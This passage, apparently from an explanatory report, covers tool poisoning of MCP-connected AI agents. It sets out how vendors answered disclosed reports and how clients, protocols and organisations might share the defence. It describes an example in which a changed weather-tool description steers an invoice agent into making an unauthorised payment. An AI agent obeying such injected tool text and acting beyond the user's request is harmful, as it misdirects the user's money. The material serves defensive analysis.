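| LangChain, first report | Authenticity of data from servers | The library is meant to pass on the information exactly as supplied |
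| LangChain, second report | Missing validation of tool inputs | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation treats servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Connecting a server is a trusted configuration choice, and users should vet it |

AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the related framework in the experiment. deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

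Each reason has some merit. LangChain's developers cannot know which tools in someone else's application should be allowed to give instructions about payments, and a library that silently edited descriptions could break legitimate tools. Microsoft and deepset are right that an attacker who controls a server already has considerable power. But trusting a weather service to provide forecasts is different from trusting it to influence payments, and MCP agents put the service's text where it can do both. A user who vets a server also cannot vet the descriptions it will send later.

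Shaikh and Montaruli argue that the rejections leave nobody responsible. They want every layer to contribute to the defence. The protocol would label text as description or instruction, frameworks would scan descriptions and detect changes, and organisations would approve servers and treat the choice of model as a security decision. They also object to relying on the model alone, because no provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection and an update could change how resistant a model is.

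The labelling proposal seems the least promising part. A malicious server could label an instruction as plain description, and an honest server's description often has to include instructions for using the tool. Detecting changes is easier to justify because the client or framework can do it without judging what the text means.

Huang and colleagues place more responsibility on clients. The tool runs on the server, but the attack works by influencing the model in the user's application, and the client passes the malicious text to that model. The client is also the only one of these layers that has access to the user's request, the tools from every server and each call before it runs. In the invoice example, it could detect that a payment had no basis in the invoice or the request, even if the weather tool never ran.

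Microsoft's guidance places more responsibility on the organisation that deploys an agent than its reply about AutoGen might suggest. Its post of 30 June 2026 describes the attack on a finance team's invoice tool, discussed earlier, as a pattern that reflects techniques seen against business agents that year. Microsoft does not identify a victim or say how often such attacks occur. It attributes the problem to organisations' trust in outside tools and denies that the attack exploits a vulnerability in Copilot.

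The post recommends reviewing a changed tool description as carefully as a changed system prompt. It also advises companies to name an owner for each outside server, enable only the tools an agent needs, inspect outgoing data and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. In Microsoft's scenario, the service owner had approved the tool without a separate security review, and the new description took effect because the system did not require new approval.

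That scenario is hard to reconcile with treating a connected server as permanently trusted. The finance team had good reason to trust the original tool but no chance to judge the new version. Microsoft's two positions are consistent only if the customer, or the application they use, keeps checking the server after approving it.

Application developers can do some of this work without waiting for better models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* argues that application code should check every tool call against what the authenticated user is allowed to do, and that payments should still require a person's approval. The permission check alone would not stop the invoice agent from making an extra payment, because the user is allowed to make payments. Requiring approval might stop it, if the user noticed the unfamiliar recipient.

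MCP could also require clients to store the approved version of each tool definition and ask the user to approve it again when it changes. This rule would depend on the client, which normally acts on the user's behalf, rather than on the honesty of the server's operator, as a rule telling servers to clean their outputs does. It would be less convenient because users would also have to reapprove tools when honest suppliers update them, and client developers may hesitate to add more approval requests if their competitors do not.
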